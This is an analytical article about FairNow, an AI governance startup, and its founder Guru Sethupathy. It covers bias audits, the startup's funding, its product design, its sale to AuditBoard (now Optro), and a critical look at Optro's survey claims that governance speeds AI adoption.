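Sethupathy didn't think bias audits were enough. He compared a bias audit to a band-aid, which anyone can apply, and governance to the work of a doctor. He admitted that setting up as an auditor wasn't very hard, although a good auditor needed to know employment law and statistics.

Sethupathy expected states to keep passing their own laws, which would let them learn from one another but make compliance difficult for national companies. Some companies had already responded by turning off their AI in New York City or California. He said a company with 50 models and 50 laws to follow would have 2,500 combinations to check. FairNow would keep track of them, and one host said the complexity was good for its business.

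In the long run, Sethupathy put much of his hope in voluntary standards, which he saw as an incentive for companies, whereas laws threatened them with penalties. He pointed to SOC 2, a standard for protecting customers' data that no law requires but many software buyers insist on. He thought an AI standard such as ISO 42001 could become just as common and cover 90 percent of what companies had to do.

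New York's fines are small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement of the law inadequate, according to a newsletter from the comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the city promised improvements. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

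## What became of FairNow, and what is Sethupathy's role now?

By June 2024 FairNow still did bias audits, but Sethupathy now named financial services and medicine as markets alongside HR, and the product had grown into a system for managing all of a company's AI. A lending model raises different legal questions from a résumé screener, but in both cases someone has to know that the system exists, judge how much harm it could do and work out which rules apply.

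On June 20 of that year, FairNow announced $3.5 million in seed funding. Technical.ly's *DMV startup that helps Fortune 100 companies with AI risks* (2024) reports that $2.5 million of this was new money and the other $1 million was converted from funds FairNow had raised earlier. The article also reports that the company beat its $3 million goal, which is true only if the earlier $1 million is counted.

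About ten people invested, led by Somen Mondal and Shaun Ricci, who had already built and sold two software companies, according to FairNow. The startup had six full-time employees and about four contractors. It had only recently begun working with clients, some of them in the Fortune 100.

### How the wider product worked

The later product had three main parts: a registry of AI systems, a risk assessment for each system, and a tool that matched each system to the rules that apply to it. Suppose an employer with offices in New York and Dublin buys software that scores résumés. (The employer and the software are invented.)

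First, someone in HR enters the tool in the registry. According to Sethupathy's *What is AI governance, and why does it matter?* (2026), an entry should include at least what the system does, who is accountable for it, whether it is high-risk, and details such as its vendor, inputs and outputs. FairNow's registry, as described in *AI Risk Registry*, came with partly completed entries for common uses and let the client assign people to approve and monitor each system.

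This step fails if nobody knows there is anything to register. *Scaling responsible innovation with AI governance*, Optro's webinar slides from May 2026, points out that vendors sometimes add AI to products without telling customers. If the employer's existing recruiting software gains a scoring feature in a routine update, HR may never fill in a form.

The next step is the risk assessment, in which the employer describes how it uses the tool and the software suggests the main risks and ways to reduce them. A résumé screener, like other hiring tools, rates as high-risk, but only if the employer answers honestly. If HR reports that recruiters only glance at the scores when they actually interview from the top of the list, the rating will be too low.

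The software then works out which rules apply. FairNow's *AI compliance software* names four factors that decide this: where the company operates or its technology is used, whether it developed the system or only uses it, what the system is for, and what data and type of AI are involved. The invented employer might get a list like this:

| Rule or standard | Why it applies | What the employer has to do |
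|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The tool's score is the main factor in screening for New York jobs | Get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants |
| EU AI Act, the European Union's AI law | The Dublin office uses the tool, and the law treats hiring as high-risk | Have trained people oversee the tool, monitor it and inform applicants |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a US government guide | The employer chose to follow it | Identify, measure and manage the tool's risks |
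| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | The employer wants a certificate to show its customers | Run a documented system for managing AI and pass an outside audit |

The first two are laws and the other two are voluntary. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Optro's slides give a new date of December 2, 2027.

FairNow broke each rule into controls, which are specific tasks to carry out and document. Many rules have similar requirements, so a client could complete a task once and count it everywhere it applied, according to an entry on FairNow that the UK government published in September 2024 and the OECD also listed. For example, if three frameworks each require 40 controls and all three share 25 of them, a company that does the shared ones only once has 70 tasks instead of 120.

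The saving depends on how similar the requirements are. The employer's own bias test might satisfy the NIST guide, but New York requires an independent auditor and a particular calculation. According to the catalogue entry, clients may still need lawyers to decide which laws apply. A complete set of controls proves only that people did the required work, and doesn't fix the weaknesses of the bias audit itself.

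FairNow told small marketing agencies using ChatGPT that they could probably manage by hand without such a product. In a 2026 article, Sethupathy suggests starting with a spreadsheet.

### The sale to AuditBoard

On October 22, 2025, AuditBoard (2025) announced a "definitive agreement" to buy FairNow. According to *AuditBoard Acquires AI Governance Platform FairNow* (Bramwell, 2025), the companies did not disclose the price, so it is unclear how well FairNow's investors did.

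The closing date isn't public either. A definitive agreement is a binding contract, and the sale itself can close weeks or months later. Five days after the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *As AI outpaces oversight, enterprises see smart governance as the road ahead* (2025) described FairNow as already acquired but still called Sethupathy its chief executive. The sale had almost certainly closed by March 17, 2026, when a press release named Sethupathy as a manager at the buyer.

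AuditBoard already had an AI governance product, announced earlier in 2025. Its chief executive, Raul Villar Jr., said adding FairNow would put the company ahead of "nascent competitive offerings." AuditBoard also cited its own survey, in which fewer than 30 percent of leaders felt prepared for coming AI governance requirements. In *Optro acquires FairNow, a purpose-built AI governance solution*, Villar (2025) presented FairNow's automated compliance work as the answer to this lack of preparedness.

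Sethupathy called the sale "the logical next step in our journey to scale our impact." His reasoning is easy to believe, since AuditBoard claims more than half of the Fortune 500 as customers and FairNow had six employees 16 months before the sale. But the sale meant a change of pitch, because AuditBoard sells general software for governance, risk and compliance (GRC), and FairNow had advertised its platform as "purpose-built for AI governance, not retrofitted" from that kind of software.

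### What Optro took from FairNow

AuditBoard announced on March 9, at an internal auditors' conference in Las Vegas, that it was changing its name to Optro (Optro, 2026). Eight days later it launched a product called Unified AI Governance. The press release for the launch does not mention FairNow.

In an April buyer's guide, *Best AI governance software in 2026*, Sullivan (2026) writes that Optro introduced AI governance features in April 2025, "incorporating technology from the FairNow acquisition." But AuditBoard didn't agree to buy FairNow until six months after that. Most likely, AuditBoard launched its own version first and added FairNow's technology later.

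Optro has not said which features came from which company. The registry, the risk scores and the matching of systems to rules resemble FairNow's product. So does the reuse of evidence across frameworks, which Optro's *AI Governance Platform* also advertises. But AuditBoard's first version may have had some of these features too. The newer material covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task with little human help. Optro offers to register each agent and attach controls to it.

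FairNow began with bias audits, but they appear in neither Sullivan's list of Optro's features nor the product page. The May slides do include bias testing, as one of several kinds of checks that feed into the governance system. Optro may still offer the audits, but it no longer puts them first.

Sullivan, a product marketing manager at Optro, ranks her employer's product first of seven in her guide. She recommends a specialist AI governance tool for companies new to AI and a broader risk platform for those with mature operations. By that advice, the old FairNow would have suited the first group and Optro suits the second.

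### General manager or vice president?

Optro's 2026 press releases and its webinar page, *Bridging the AI oversight gap*, list Sethupathy as general manager of AI governance. *Scaling responsible innovation with AI governance*, a page about an Optro-sponsored session from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives the same title.

The biography under Sethupathy's February 2026 article gives his title as vice president instead. It also uses the name Optro, which the company adopted in March, so someone must have edited the page after publication, and the title can't be dated. However, Optro also listed him as "VP, AI Governance" in the program for a workshop on October 13, 2026.

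Sethupathy could have changed jobs, or the two titles could equally describe one job, with vice president as the rank and general manager as the role. Optro has not announced a change. The October program is the latest dated listing, and most of the 2026 sources use the title "general manager."

### A decade of work

At AuditBoard's conference in October 2025, Sethupathy gave an interview to theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video channel. He argued that even if AI never improved, companies would have a decade of work putting it to use, and that they had to decide where to use it and how to govern it. He expected companies to run dozens or even hundreds of AI systems before long, some in roles that people used to fill, and thought leaving the systems ungoverned would create "huge amounts of business risk." AuditBoard sponsored theCUBE's coverage of the event, though SiliconANGLE says sponsors had no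 editorial control.

He did not explain how he arrived at a decade. The number of systems is easier to accept, at least for large companies, because nearly every business software vendor is adding AI. That doesn't mean every system needs much oversight. If a company has 200 systems and 180 of them summarize meetings or correct spelling, the serious work is overseeing the other 20.

By March 2026, Sethupathy was predicting in a press release from Optro that overseeing and governing AI agents will become an organization's main work as the agents take on more complex tasks. This forecast covers nearly all office work and, if correct, would make his product central to every company.

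### The survey of 822 decision-makers

The press release announced a survey of 822 people who make or influence decisions about audit, GRC and IT. They worked in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to Optro's *The AI oversight gap*. Mid-East.Info's *75% of Firms to Boost GRC Investments* reports that the respondents came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for location and role. It adds that all worked at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue and had to pass screening questions about their knowledge and attention.

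Optro's main finding was that oversight of AI lagged behind its use. It reported that 85 percent of organizations had built AI into their core operations or several functions, but only 25 percent had a comprehensive view of how employees used it. About 80 percent described unapproved use of AI by staff as moderate or worse. Over the previous year, 40 percent had dealt with inaccurate AI output, 27 percent with data breaches, and 26 percent with regulatory actions.

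The 85 percent figure is compatible with Sethupathy's decade of work, because a company that has deployed AI in only two departments can count as using it in "multiple functions" with most of the work still to do.

Optro's *AI governance stats for 2026* (2026) reports that half of the organizations had policies on AI use and data, 34 percent had an inventory of their models and 21 percent tested for bias. Yet 58 percent of leaders believed their controls were keeping pace with AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent believed this without having an inventory of the models they were supposed to control. This is the survey's most useful result, because respondents had no obvious reason to make themselves look inconsistent.

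The sample poorly represents businesses in general. It excludes smaller companies, and its respondents work on risk and help choose software like Optro's. They may notice problems others miss, or they may have an interest in larger budgets. About 72 percent expected to spend more on GRC technology, and 43 percent named AI governance products as a priority. Optro sells those products, commissioned the survey and uses the results to recommend more governance.

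Optro's sales interest also shows in how it treats deadlines. On May 14, 2026, its statistics article predicted a rush of spending on EU AI Act compliance in late 2026 and 2027. The slides for Sethupathy's webinar that day reported that the main high-risk rules had been delayed until December 2027. The article does not mention the delay, though companies may well start preparing a year early.

### Does governance speed up adoption?

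In these years, Sethupathy has mainly argued that governance helps companies adopt AI faster. In 2024 he called business and regulatory risk the "number one factor holding back adoption." If a company's lawyers and customers don't trust a system, it will sit unused, so earning their trust removes an obstacle. He has compared AI to early cars, which arrived before seatbelts and speed limits. In his 2026 article, he adds that teams lose less time when they know who decides and what the rules allow.

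Whether a standard review saves time depends largely on what the company would have done without it. A four-week review saves eight weeks if the legal, security and HR departments would each have started from scratch and taken twelve weeks in total. If the team would have skipped the review, it adds four weeks but may prevent an expensive mistake.

In the March press release, Sethupathy said "our research shows" that organizations with built-in oversight move faster. The figures in that release and in the statistics article don't compare how fast well-governed and poorly governed companies adopt AI. His slides cite an IBM finding that organizations investing in AI governance have 34 percent higher operating profits. That finding is about profit rather than speed, and the link could run the other way, since profitable companies can more easily afford governance staff.

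Outside evidence supports the premise better than the conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that security worries were a big factor holding back AI in large businesses. In a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, covered by the Journal of Accountancy, 46 percent of leaders named governance or compliance barriers as a reason AI projects underperformed or failed, more than named any other factor. That could mean too little governance or too much. A Grant Thornton partner said that companies with good governance were moving faster, but the firm sells governance advice.

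Dataversity reported a survey in which nearly 45 percent of respondents, and 56 percent of technical leaders, called pressure to move quickly the main obstacle to governance. They evidently find that governance takes time, at least at first. The article still argues that good governance makes teams faster.

Companies that choose strong governance probably differ from the rest in size, money and skill, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of governance. Sethupathy's offshoring paper dealt with a similar problem. A better test would follow similar companies that introduced the same review process at different times, and measure how long their AI projects took to go from proposal to use before and after the process was introduced.
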